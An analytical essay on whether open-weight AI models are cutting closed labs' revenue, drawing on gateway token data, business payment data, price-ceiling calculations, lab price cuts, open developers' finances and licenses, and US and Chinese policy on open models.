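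The October report put open models' token share at 70% but gave no spending figure. If open models' prices were between a tenth and a sixth of closed models' prices, the formula gives open models 19% to 28% of spending. That would be a large rise from under 4% in June, but closed models would still receive most of the money.

Anthropic has lost hardly any of its share of the gateway's spending so far. It received 61% in June, while handling 32% of the tokens, then 65% in July and 64% in August. Kitson reports that its share of spending has been at least 61% every month since December. The combined share of the four largest American labs fell from 95% in June to 89% in July, and Google accounted for most of that drop.

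Vercel values each request at the developer's published price, because some customers connect their own accounts with the labs and Vercel doesn't know what they paid. If closed labs give their large customers bigger discounts than open developers do, closed models' real share of spending is somewhat lower than the index shows.

### Why spending shares can hide a loss

Suppose a firm moves a job that costs $10 at a closed lab to an open model that does it for $1. The lab loses $10 of revenue, but spending on open models rises by only $1. The customer saves the other $9, which no longer counts as spending on any model. The labs can therefore lose much more revenue than open models' small share of spending suggests.

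Of every $100 that customers spent on the gateway in August, $14 went to open models and $86 to closed ones. Vaughan-Nichols calculates that closed tokens cost about 7.8 times as much as open ones, so the open tokens would have cost about $109 at the average closed price. If all of them had replaced closed tokens at that price, closed developers would have lost more than half of their potential revenue on the gateway. If customers would not have done any of this work at closed prices, the loss would be zero.

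The true loss is probably far below the upper limit. Customers who had to pay almost eight times as much would have used fewer tokens, and much of what DeepSeek took over from Google was already cheap. Narrowing the range further would take evidence of what the same customers bought before they used open models, or would have bought without them, which shares of tokens and spending don't provide.

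### Customers

Ramp, which businesses in the United States use to pay bills and card expenses, can count how many of them pay a given AI company. It uses payments to model-serving platforms, such as inference providers and gateways, as a proxy for open-model use, which it doesn't measure directly. The share of AI-spending businesses that paid such a platform rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 5.8% in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). It was 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August.

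Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) puts the August figure at 3.6% of all businesses, including those that buy no AI, while 43.8% paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Interest seems to have grown since then. In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026), Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, reports that DeepSeek appeared twice on Ramp's October list of trending software vendors, along with platforms that give access to cheaper models.

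The 6.4% may be too high, since these platforms also sell closed models and some of their customers may use nothing else. Ramp thinks the true share of firms using open models is probably lower. But its count misses open models that firms run on their own servers, and it can miss those used through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, where the cost may be part of a general cloud bill. It also misses use through other products. For example, a law firm that subscribes to Harvey, whose Tenet model is built on Kimi K3, pays Harvey rather than one of these platforms. Real use could therefore be well above 6.4%, especially among large firms.

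The number of firms using open models is also a poor measure of how much revenue is at stake. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. These are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If that 1% moved half of its work to open models, the labs would lose two-fifths of their business revenue, but the number of firms using open models would hardly change.

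Firms that use model-serving platforms spend heavily on AI. In June, the median one spent $248 per employee, about 23 times the $10.59 at the median AI-spending business. But most spend far less than the heaviest spenders. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the top 1% of businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July and the top 10% spent $650.

Ramp finds that businesses buying AI for the first time still choose the American labs, so OpenAI and Anthropic are still gaining new customers. But it also finds that advanced users increasingly spend on open models. Because adoption is growing more slowly, more of the labs' growth has to come from existing customers, and the heaviest spenders among them are also the ones trying open models.

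### Keeping the lab but moving the work

Hardly any firm on Ramp has left the closed labs altogether. In June, 93.2% of the businesses that used a model-serving platform also paid Anthropic, 85.8% paid OpenAI, and 96.4% paid at least one of them. The other 3.6% paid neither, and they make up about two in every thousand businesses that spend on AI.

Platform users are more likely than other AI buyers to be the labs' customers. In October, 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for AI and 44.8% paid Anthropic, so about 79% of AI buyers paid Anthropic. Among platform users, the share was 93% in June. Ramp concludes from this overlap that open models don't appear to be replacing OpenAI or Anthropic, and suggests that cheaper models let these firms do more with AI.

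The overlap shows that firms rarely replace a lab completely, but they could still be replacing it one task at a time. A firm that sends only its doubtful cases to Claude, as in the cascade described earlier, can cut what it pays Anthropic by 80% and still count among the 96.4%. Firms that split their work this way will nearly always have both kinds of supplier, so we would expect a high overlap whether or not open models are taking work from the labs.

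The high spending of platform users doesn't settle the matter either, because firms that already use a lot of AI have the most to gain from a cheaper model. They would be the first to sign up for a platform, even if it then lowered their bills. Platform users' median spending rose by 21% between May and June, which makes large overall savings unlikely. But this figure covers all their AI spending, including what they pay the platforms, and spending might have risen even faster without open models.

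On Vercel's gateway, teams that make more than 10 million requests a month regularly use 35 models on average, while those that make between 100 and 1,000 use one, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Three in four teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July changed at least a tenth of their model mix within the month. In coding, the gateway's largest use by tokens, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the volume in July, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending.

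Some of the work that leaves an expensive closed model goes to a cheaper one from the same lab. Nine out of ten teams using Fable 5 cut back in August, and more of them switched to Anthropic's Opus 5 than to any other model. Opus 5 costs about half as much per token, so Anthropic kept the customers but earned less from each token they moved. Among the top 1% of businesses on Ramp, AI spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August. Ramp blames summer holidays, price cuts and a shift to the labs' standard models, and says open models don't seem to be the cause.

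### The use that nobody counts

Lambert, who tracks open-model adoption, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". In *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026), he writes that the big cloud companies probably serve a lot of open-model traffic, but he hasn't seen any of them separate it from their other traffic.

Inference providers publish token counts that are much larger than those of Vercel's gateway. In early November, Fireworks announced that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customized models, about as much as the gateway might handle in a month. Constellation Research gave the same number in August for all of Fireworks' traffic, so it isn't clear what the company is counting. Together AI, another provider, says it handles more than 400 trillion tokens a month. Both companies benefit from reporting large numbers, and tokens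 on small customized models may bring in very little money. Still, if the counts are roughly right, most business use of open models happens outside the gateways with the best public data.

Self-hosting is even harder to detect in payment data, where the only sign might be that a firm's bill from OpenAI or Anthropic shrinks, or grows more slowly than similar firms' bills.

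## How open models can lower prices for customers who stay

A firm's bill from a closed lab can shrink even if the firm moves no work to an open model. When an open model would do the job nearly as well for a tenth of the price, the lab may have to charge less to keep the customer.

### The price ceiling

For any task, there is a highest price at which the customer still does better with the closed model. Rearranging the rule for choosing between two models gives

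highest closed price = open price + (closed success rate − open success rate) × cost of a failure.

Everything after the plus sign is what the closed model's extra quality is worth to this customer. The open price tends to stay near the cost of running the model, because any provider with suitable hardware can download the same weights and undercut a competitor that charges much more than that.

Take the open model from the earlier example, which costs $0.05 per task and succeeds 94% of the time, and the closed one that succeeds 97% of the time. The closed lab's highest price depends on what a failure costs:

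| Cost of one failure | Highest price per task, closed model |
|---|---|
| $2 | $0.11 |
| $15 | $0.50 |
| $100 | $3.05 |

Suppose an insurer buys a million routine claim summaries a month from a closed lab at $0.50 each, so the lab collects $500,000 a month. A competing open model then appears, and the lab keeps the insurer by cutting its price to $0.11. The lab now collects $110,000 a month, which is 78% less. The open model has gained no customers, tokens or spending, so none of those measures would show the lab's loss.

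The price cut makes sense only if the lab's running costs are low enough. If a summary costs the lab $0.08 to produce, it still earns $0.03 on each one after the cut, down from $0.42. If a summary costs it $0.20, matching the open model's price would lose money, and the lab should give up the sale.

Most customers have a mix of work. Suppose 100,000 of the insurer's million claims are disputed, and a failure on one of those costs $100. The formula would allow a price of $3.05 per disputed claim, but assume another closed lab sells an equally good model for $0.50. If the first lab keeps its price at $0.50 for all claims, it loses the routine ones and collects $50,000. If it cuts its price to $0.11 for all claims, it collects $110,000. It collects the most, $149,000, by selling its best model at $0.50 for the disputed claims and a small model at $0.11 that handles only routine claims well.

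A customer compares all the alternatives, including the other lab's $0.50 model, and the lowest price ceiling that any of them implies limits what a lab can charge. An open model lowers a lab's price only where it sets that lowest ceiling, or where it has already forced another closed lab to charge less.

The price ceiling also falls as the open model improves. If the open model's success rate rises from 94% to 96%, the ceiling for a task where a failure costs $15 drops from $0.50 to $0.20. A customer will pay the lab somewhat more than this ceiling to avoid testing and installing another model. That premium is probably small at a company like AT&T, whose gateway already changes models between turns of a conversation.

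### What businesses paid per token

Ramp's effective price is what American businesses pay per million tokens, averaged over the models they use. According to Ramp, it fell 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) gives a slightly earlier and higher peak, $1.22 in late February, and a fall of 48% by October, which would put the price at about $0.63. In November Kharazian reported that it had fallen another 21% in a month, which would leave it at about $0.50 if it started from $0.63.

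The index covers only what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. A task that moves from Claude to DeepSeek drops out of the average, so its new, lower price doesn't reduce the average. Its departure could even raise the average if the task had been running on one of the labs' cheaper models. An index from Silicon Data, which tracks AI prices, does include the shift toward open models. It fell 54%, from $2.07 in late May to less than $1 in October.

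Much of the drop in Ramp's index came within a few weeks. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that from August 1 to early September, OpenAI's effective price fell by 38% to $0.48 and Anthropic's by 22% to $0.90, which implies prices of about $0.77 and $1.15 on August 1. If the two labs sold roughly equal numbers of tokens, their combined price on August 1 was about $0.96, and more than half of the decline since March came after that date.

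The effective price can fall without any lab changing its price list, because customers can switch to cheaper models. The frontier models' share of tokens on Ramp fell from 53% in August to 45% in September, as some companies made a standard model such as GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet the default for their employees.

Caching has a similar effect. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Phillips that agents, which work through long series of steps, reuse much of their earlier text, and that providers charge far less for reused tokens. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, puts the discount at up to 90%. For example, a lab might charge $5 per million new tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones. If the cached share of a customer's input rises from 80% to 90%, the average input price falls 32%, from $1.40 to $0.95 per million tokens, even though the model and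 list prices stay the same.

Ramp's sample also leaves out a lot of business. Tunguz points out that corporate card data excludes sales through cloud marketplaces and contracts that large companies sign directly with the labs. Large customers usually negotiate, so their prices may have moved differently.

### The labs' price cuts

The labs also cut their list prices. On July 30, OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cuts Prices on Select Models to Make High-Volume Work Economical* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：将GPT-5.6Luna的价格下调80%* gives the new prices per million tokens as $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output with Luna, and $2 and $12 with Terra. OpenAI did not change the price of Sol, its flagship at the time. Summarizing a 10,000-token claim file in 500 tokens now costs about a quarter of a cent with Luna, down from 1.3 cents. The same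 summary costs 2.6 cents with Terra.

A lab worried about open models would cut prices this way, deeply for routine work and not at all for the hardest. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that Luna was cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. She also said she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. That would make prices harder to compare, but open models would still limit what OpenAI could charge, because a customer can work out what a completed task costs with an open model.

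OpenAI also gave its subscribers more usage for the same money. It did not change the prices or allowances of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, but Luna and Terra now use up less of the allowance. The extra usage takes more of the lab's computing power and gives subscribers a reason to stay. It reduces revenue only if they buy fewer extra credits or move to a cheaper plan.

Anthropic has lowered prices through new models and contract discounts. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, according to CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026). SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

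According to Anthropic's amended stock-market filing, quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), higher usage increased revenue between the second and third quarters, but "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts" offset about $600 million of the increase. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reverses this, reporting that higher usage only partly made up for the reductions. That can't be right, because its own figures show revenue rising from $11.555 billion to $16.956 billion. If usage had been the same at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

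So the reductions cost Anthropic about 3.4% of what it would otherwise have earned that quarter. Any cuts it made partway through the quarter will have a larger effect on the next one. The $600 million probably doesn't include revenue lost when customers moved to a cheaper Anthropic model, since they paid an unchanged price for a different product. The quoted passage doesn't link the reductions to open models, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole amount as revenue Anthropic lost to them.

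SaaStr argues that price cuts explain more of Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown than summer holidays do. Anthropic added $5.40 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.84 billion in the second quarter. SaaStr calculates that to explain the difference, an August lull would have to be about two and a half times as large as the Christmas one. That is a good argument against holidays as the only cause, but $600 million is just 42% of the $1.44 billion difference. More than half of the slowdown still needs another explanation, such as customers switching to cheaper models or running out of new work to add.

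### What customers will pay for the best model

Claude Fable 5 was an early test of how much extra quality is worth to businesses. Ramp considered it the most capable model on the market when it came out. It cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's models, while Sol made up 25% of tokens and 23% of spending at OpenAI. Ramp concluded that Fable 5 had shown a new upper limit on what businesses will pay for AI.

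The comparison makes Fable 5 look less successful than it was, because each percentage is a share of a different company's sales. In July, Fable 5 brought in about three-quarters as much money as Sol. The shares also imply that a Fable 5 token cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models. A token from Sol, OpenAI's flagship, cost about 10% less than the average token from OpenAI's other models, perhaps because so many of Sol's tokens were cached.

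A month is also a short time for companies to adopt a new model, and some had reasons other than price to hold back, including Anthropic's data-retention terms for Fable 5. Ramp notes that the businesses in this sample are somewhat more technical than its usual ones, so real uptake was probably even lower, which would strengthen its conclusion.

What a customer will pay depends on the alternatives, so calling the result an upper bound goes too far. Kharazian, who wrote Ramp's analysis, told Roytburg much the same a month later: "Prices are relative to the other products available on the market." For many Fable 5 users, the best alternative was also closed, usually Opus 5 on Vercel's gateway. Businesses still pay for high-end models, too. Opus, Fable, Sol and OpenAI's newer Astra accounted for 69.5% of spending on Ramp in October, up from 67.7% in September.

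Fable 5's slow start shows that a lead on benchmarks doesn't guarantee a large premium. But it is weak evidence about the effect of open models, because competition from Sol and Opus 5 could have caused the slow start even if there were no open models.

### Did open models cause the fall?

In September, Kharazian wrote that the drop in prices and spending did not seem to come from open or Chinese models, because few businesses use platforms offering them. He told Roytburg that labs had been forced to cut prices and that customers were trading down to simpler models.

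But in the insurer example, the lab loses 78% of its revenue even though nobody adopts the open model, so low adoption can't rule out an effect on prices. The ceiling argument can't show that there was an effect either, because it fits any level of adoption, including zero. Kharazian's two explanations describe how the price fell more than why. He says that the labs had to cut prices, but not who forced them to.

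Others attribute falling prices partly to open models. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, told Phillips that prices fell partly because customers now move work from frontier models to open ones, and partly because each generation of closed models launches at a lower price. *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra models* (Dunya News, 2026) presents the July cuts as a response to cheaper Chinese rivals. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), published in late November, attributes falling prices to both open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

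That price war could account for a lot. OpenAI charges about half as much per token as Anthropic and has been gaining tokens as a result. Kharazian told Phillips that a new model's release can move billions of dollars of business spending between providers, which gives each lab a strong reason to undercut the other even without open models. He also thinks Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its advantage is shrinking. A third closed competitor, SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is adding to the pressure. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid it rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%.

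Prices might also have fallen because models became cheaper to run. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that since 2023 the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year. Tunguz reports that the rent for AI chips rose by 48% over the past year, so cheaper chips can't be the reason in 2026. He points instead to smaller models, reuse of earlier answers and routing of easy questions to small models inside the labs.

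Efficiency alone doesn't explain why customers got the savings, because a lab without competitors could keep much of them as profit. Some of efficiency's effect on the labs' prices comes through open models, which also become cheaper to run. That lowers the open price in the formula and therefore the ceiling.

The most careful study of list prices, Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), adjusts for capability, because a simple average could fall just because more weak models were on sale. It estimated each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores and used 21,024 posted prices to track the price of a given level of capability each month. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). The prices of models already on sale hardly changed, and nearly all of the fall came from better new models launching at close to the prices of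 the models they surpassed.

Zhu's index did not fall from January to July 2026, so the drop in Ramp's effective price in the spring and early summer probably came from something that list prices don't capture, such as trading down, caching or private discounts. OpenAI's cuts at the end of July look unusual by comparison, because they lowered the price of existing models, and Luna's by a lot. This suggests that OpenAI was under pressure, and at the cheap end of the market some of that pressure very likely came from open models. DeepSeek was gaining tokens rapidly at the time, though Google's cheap models also competed with Luna.

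The case that open models pushed prices down is much weaker for the labs' best models. OpenAI did not change Sol's price, and competition from other closed models is enough to explain why Fable 5 struggled to command a premium.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

Ramp could resolve part of the problem with its daily data on which models businesses use. It could calculate how the price changed for the same customers using the same models with the same share of cached tokens. Any fall in that price would be a price cut or a discount, and the rest of the overall fall would come from customers switching to cheaper models and caching more. The same calculation for contracts and cloud sales would require data that only the labs and their partners have.

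Finding out why the labs cut prices is harder. One approach is to look at timing. If open models are responsible, closed labs should cut prices soon after a strong open release, and cut most on the models closest to it in capability, whereas cuts caused by rivalry among closed labs should follow closed releases. But open and closed releases often coincide. One of the largest falls in Zhu's index came in February 2025, when both DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and OpenAI's closed o3-mini entered the data. Other large falls came in May and September of that year, when the new entries included small closed models from OpenAI.

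Comparing customers would separate the effect of open models from that of competition between frontier labs. Some American companies refuse to use Chinese models, and others do work for which no open model is good enough yet. If open models drive discounts, these customers should get smaller discounts than similar companies that could credibly switch. A price war between OpenAI and Anthropic would help both groups about equally. Records of negotiations would be even more direct evidence, since they might show whether a customer got its discount by threatening to move to Kimi K3 or to GPT-5.6 Sol.

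Data on the labs' costs would help show how much of the fall in prices comes from efficiency. A lab's profit margin on each model stays the same if its cost per token falls as fast as its price, and shrinks if competition forces prices down faster than costs. Anthropic's overall adjusted operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, but Nolan reports that this was largely because it had to buy expensive computing power at short notice. A company-wide margin also includes the cost of research and training, so measuring the role of efficiency would require the cost of serving each model.

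## Who pays for open models, and whether they will keep coming

Open models keep up the pressure on closed labs only if developers keep releasing strong new ones, and somebody has to pay to train them.

### Selling access to a model that anyone can host

DeepSeek earns money by hosting its own open models. Its revenue from January to July 2026 was 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), about ten times its total for all of 2025, Nolan reports. Anthropic took in $70.7 million every thirteen hours in the second quarter. The DeepSeek figures come from two people who know the company's finances, according to The Information's *Deepseek*.

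DeepSeek's gross margin on API sales, which give customers' software direct access to its models, was 82.9%, so each dollar of sales cost it about 17 cents to serve. That margin is surprisingly wide for models that anyone can host. Perhaps DeepSeek runs them more cheaply than other hosts can, and those hosts' costs set the price. The company's overall margin was only 44.6%, probably because its free consumer app uses computing power but brings in no money.

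Gross margin leaves out research, including the cost of training the next model. DeepSeek had about 212 million yuan left after direct costs but made a net loss of 715 million, so its other expenses came to roughly 927 million yuan, or $20 million a month.

Sales then rose sharply. Sacra, an investor research site, puts DeepSeek's annualized revenue at $450 million in July and $1 billion in September. If the July figure is right, July brought in more than half of the revenue for the first seven months. At September's rate and the same overall margin, DeepSeek would have had about $37 million a month to cover those $20 million in other monthly costs. It could have made a profit if those costs had not risen, but they probably rose, because the company is trying to raise $7.4 billion, enough to cover them for about thirty years.

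Higher prices contributed to the growth. In August DeepSeek announced a "significant" increase, which Semafor's *DeepSeek warns of price increase* (2026) linked to Chinese companies' need to make money. DeepSeek had already doubled its prices during peak hours. Tencent Cloud had raised its prices twice that year and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, three times, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*. DeepSeek's API margin suggests that it wasn't selling tokens for less than it cost to run the model, so scarce computing power and the cost of research are better explanations for its increase.

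Other Chinese developers depend on investors too. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, according to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). It had raised more than $5.5 billion by September and planned to raise another $3 billion by selling shares in Hong Kong, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). In the first half of 2026, MiniMax made a gross profit of $20.8 million, according to TechNode, and spent fourteen times as much, $297 million, on research, according to its interim results.

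For now, investors pay for most of the training. They will keep paying only while they expect profits, which gives developers a reason to start charging for what they used to give away.

### What a revenue share does to the price

Moonshot's July 2025 license for Kimi K2 required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compares it with the license for K3, released a year later. Under the K3 license, a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Almost every cloud company that resells models is above that limit, according to the newsletter Interconnected, while a firm that runs K3 only for its own work should still pay nothing.

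Few firms will run K3 themselves, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a great deal of hardware. Most business use will go through hosts that owe Moonshot a share of their revenue. In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*. The talks were at an early stage, but Moonshot had already signed similar deals with some smaller platforms. One difficulty is that the host would both count the tokens and pay according to that count, as The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out. Another is whether Moonshot could see any customer data.

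A host that gives up 30% of its revenue has to charge 43% more to keep the same amount (1 / 0.7 = 1.43). In the earlier example, the open model cost $0.05 per task. If the host needs to keep all of that, its price rises to about $0.071, and the most that a closed lab can charge rises by the same two cents:

| Cost of one failure | Highest closed price, no revenue share | Highest closed price, 30% share | Increase |
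|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.11 | $0.13 | 19% |
| $15 | $0.50 | $0.52 | 4% |
| $100 | $3.05 | $3.07 | 0.7% |

The fee helps closed labs most on routine work, where the open model's price makes up much of the ceiling.

The license fee also matters for strong open models that are already fairly expensive. At the end of July, seven hosts offered K3 on OpenRouter, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Claude Opus 5.5, which came out later, costs $4 and $20, so K3 is only a quarter cheaper per token. If these hosts pay Moonshot 30% of their K3 revenue, then without the fee they could charge $2.10 and $10.50, about half the price of Opus 5.5, and keep just as much. The identical prices may mean the license has reduced competition between hosts, though the hosts may simply have copied Moonshot's price in the first days after the release.

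Other developers have also limited free commercial use. MiniMax's M2.7 license leaves the model free for personal, non-profit and research use, according to BestHub, which links the change to Chinese cloud companies selling cheap coding plans based on open models. Alibaba is seeking revenue-sharing deals with major users of its new open model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a license with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use the model for free, which implies some will have to pay or negotiate.

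Fees like these make it more likely that strong open models will keep coming, but they also reduce the savings that make customers switch.

### Developers that earn their money elsewhere

A company can afford to give away a model if this helps it sell something people use with the model, such as Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had revenue of $96 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so spending $1 billion a year on open models would take less than 0.3% of its sales. It has also reportedly agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models. But Nvidia earns nothing extra when a job moves from Claude to an open model on the same kind of chip. It gains if cheap models lead people to use more computing power overall, or if work moves to its chips from those that Google and Amazon design.

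Alibaba sells cloud capacity, and its open Qwen models can attract developers who then rent its servers. But those developers can just as easily run Qwen on another company's cloud, so Alibaba is experimenting with offering the most advanced version only on its own. Cloud companies may therefore release good open models without releasing their best ones.

Meta also keeps its best model closed. It released Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026, after launching the more advanced Muse Wonder as a proprietary model (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it has much less to lose from cheap AI than OpenAI or Anthropic. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) suggests that Meta also wants to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals', and to gain political support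 by offering an American alternative to Chinese models. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Patience (2026) sees the release as a way to get Meta's AI onto computers and other devices that Meta doesn't control.

These motives are plausible, but Meta's policy has still shifted. Meta began releasing open Llama models in 2023, later mixed open releases with closed ones, and in August 2026 promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 only five days after launching it as a closed model. It could change its policy again if Muse Wonder sells well.

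OpenAI also publishes open models, under the name GPT-OSS. They can attract developers who would otherwise start with DeepSeek or Qwen and who may later buy OpenAI's closed models. But OpenAI has little reason to publish a model that would replace those closed models, so its open releases are unlikely to reduce its revenue much.

Beijing has spent years promoting open AI to expand its influence abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. State-owned China Mobile has invested in Moonshot, alongside private companies such as Tencent and Meituan. But Beijing could also restrict open releases for political reasons.

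### Publicity, chips and distillation

Interconnected reports that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones. Openness brought it users, feedback and investors. Now that K3 has made the front page of the *New York Times*, Moonshot has less need for the publicity from releasing weights. It sold K3 only through its own platform for eleven days before publishing the weights. If developers delayed publishing weights for longer, say three months, open models would fall another three months behind the frontier.

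A shortage of chips can make Chinese models weaker while giving their developers a reason to keep them open. US export controls deny Chinese developers the most advanced AI chips, which limits the models they can train. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that this "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency," according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot also had too few chips to serve its customers and paused new sign-ups after K3's launch. Publishing the weights let other companies supply the missing capacity.

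Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, which takes far less computing power than training from scratch. Developers often distill their own models, as Meta did to make its small Muse Glimmer models from Muse Spark. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. On July 22, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3 and of getting access to restricted Nvidia chips, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

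Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, closed labs have been paying for part of their competitors' research, and preventing distillation would make open models fall further behind. The effect would be much smaller if Moonshot is right. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against distillation.

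### The American debate over a ban

In July 2026, news spread that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened Moonshot with sanctions. A ban would cover nearly all the open-model use in Vercel's token figures, because the four open developers Vercel counts are all Chinese. Businesses could still use American models such as Muse Spark Open, but would have fewer suppliers.

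Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed it, and Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Some accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published on July 27. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that a ban would miss the main dangers, because hostile governments can train models in secret and the people likely to misuse open models are not legitimate American businesses. He added that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. He called for stricter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale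 distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He accepted the letter's point that open weights strengthen competition in at least some uses, but doubted its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Going by Anthropic's public position, the accusation is wrong about the ban, but the company would still gain from the measures it does support. Amodei himself says Chinese developers need American chips and distillation to stay close to the frontier. Cutting off both would weaken Anthropic's cheapest competitors while leaving their existing models legal to use. This doesn't show that the security argument is insincere, and Amodei says he has held these positions for many years. The letter's supporters also had business interests. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Google offers such models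 through its cloud.

A ban might be hard to enforce against a model that people can download. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argues that courts might treat such a download as an exempt transfer of information. K3's license weakens that protection because large hosts now need a contract with Moonshot. If the US government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, hosts carrying out that contract would clearly be doing business with a sanctioned company. Charging for K3 has therefore made it easier for the government to keep the model off American clouds.

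### China's draft export controls

Beijing could also restrict the supply of open models. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain leading capabilities, could face restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

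The draft is fairly lenient toward open models. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which could include automatic licenses, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. In the meantime, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies. The proposal did not immediately stop open releases. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights became available for download that same month.

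The harder case is a large model whose weights are still private, because it isn't yet public technology and publishing it would send it abroad. If licenses are automatic, this makes little difference, but a licensing system also gives officials a way to hold a model back. In July, before the draft appeared, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advised against assuming that every future Chinese release would be open.

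The draft also does not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, but it can cover a model that runs on a customer's own servers abroad. Chinese developers would therefore face fewer obstacles selling access to a closed model than publishing an open-weight one. Cheap Chinese AI would still compete with the American labs on price, but it would no longer suit firms that want to run the model themselves.

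### Why old weights lose value

If every developer stopped publishing open models, businesses would still have the ones they had already downloaded, because nobody can recall the files. A government can still forbid companies to use them, and a license can limit what a cloud company may sell.

If no new open models were released for a year, their lag behind closed models, which Mozilla estimated at 4.4 months, would grow to 16.4 months. The best closed model could then handle tasks about eight times as long as the best open one could, up from 1.74 times. Firms could narrow the gap on their own work by fine-tuning existing open models, but new kinds of work would mostly go to closed labs.

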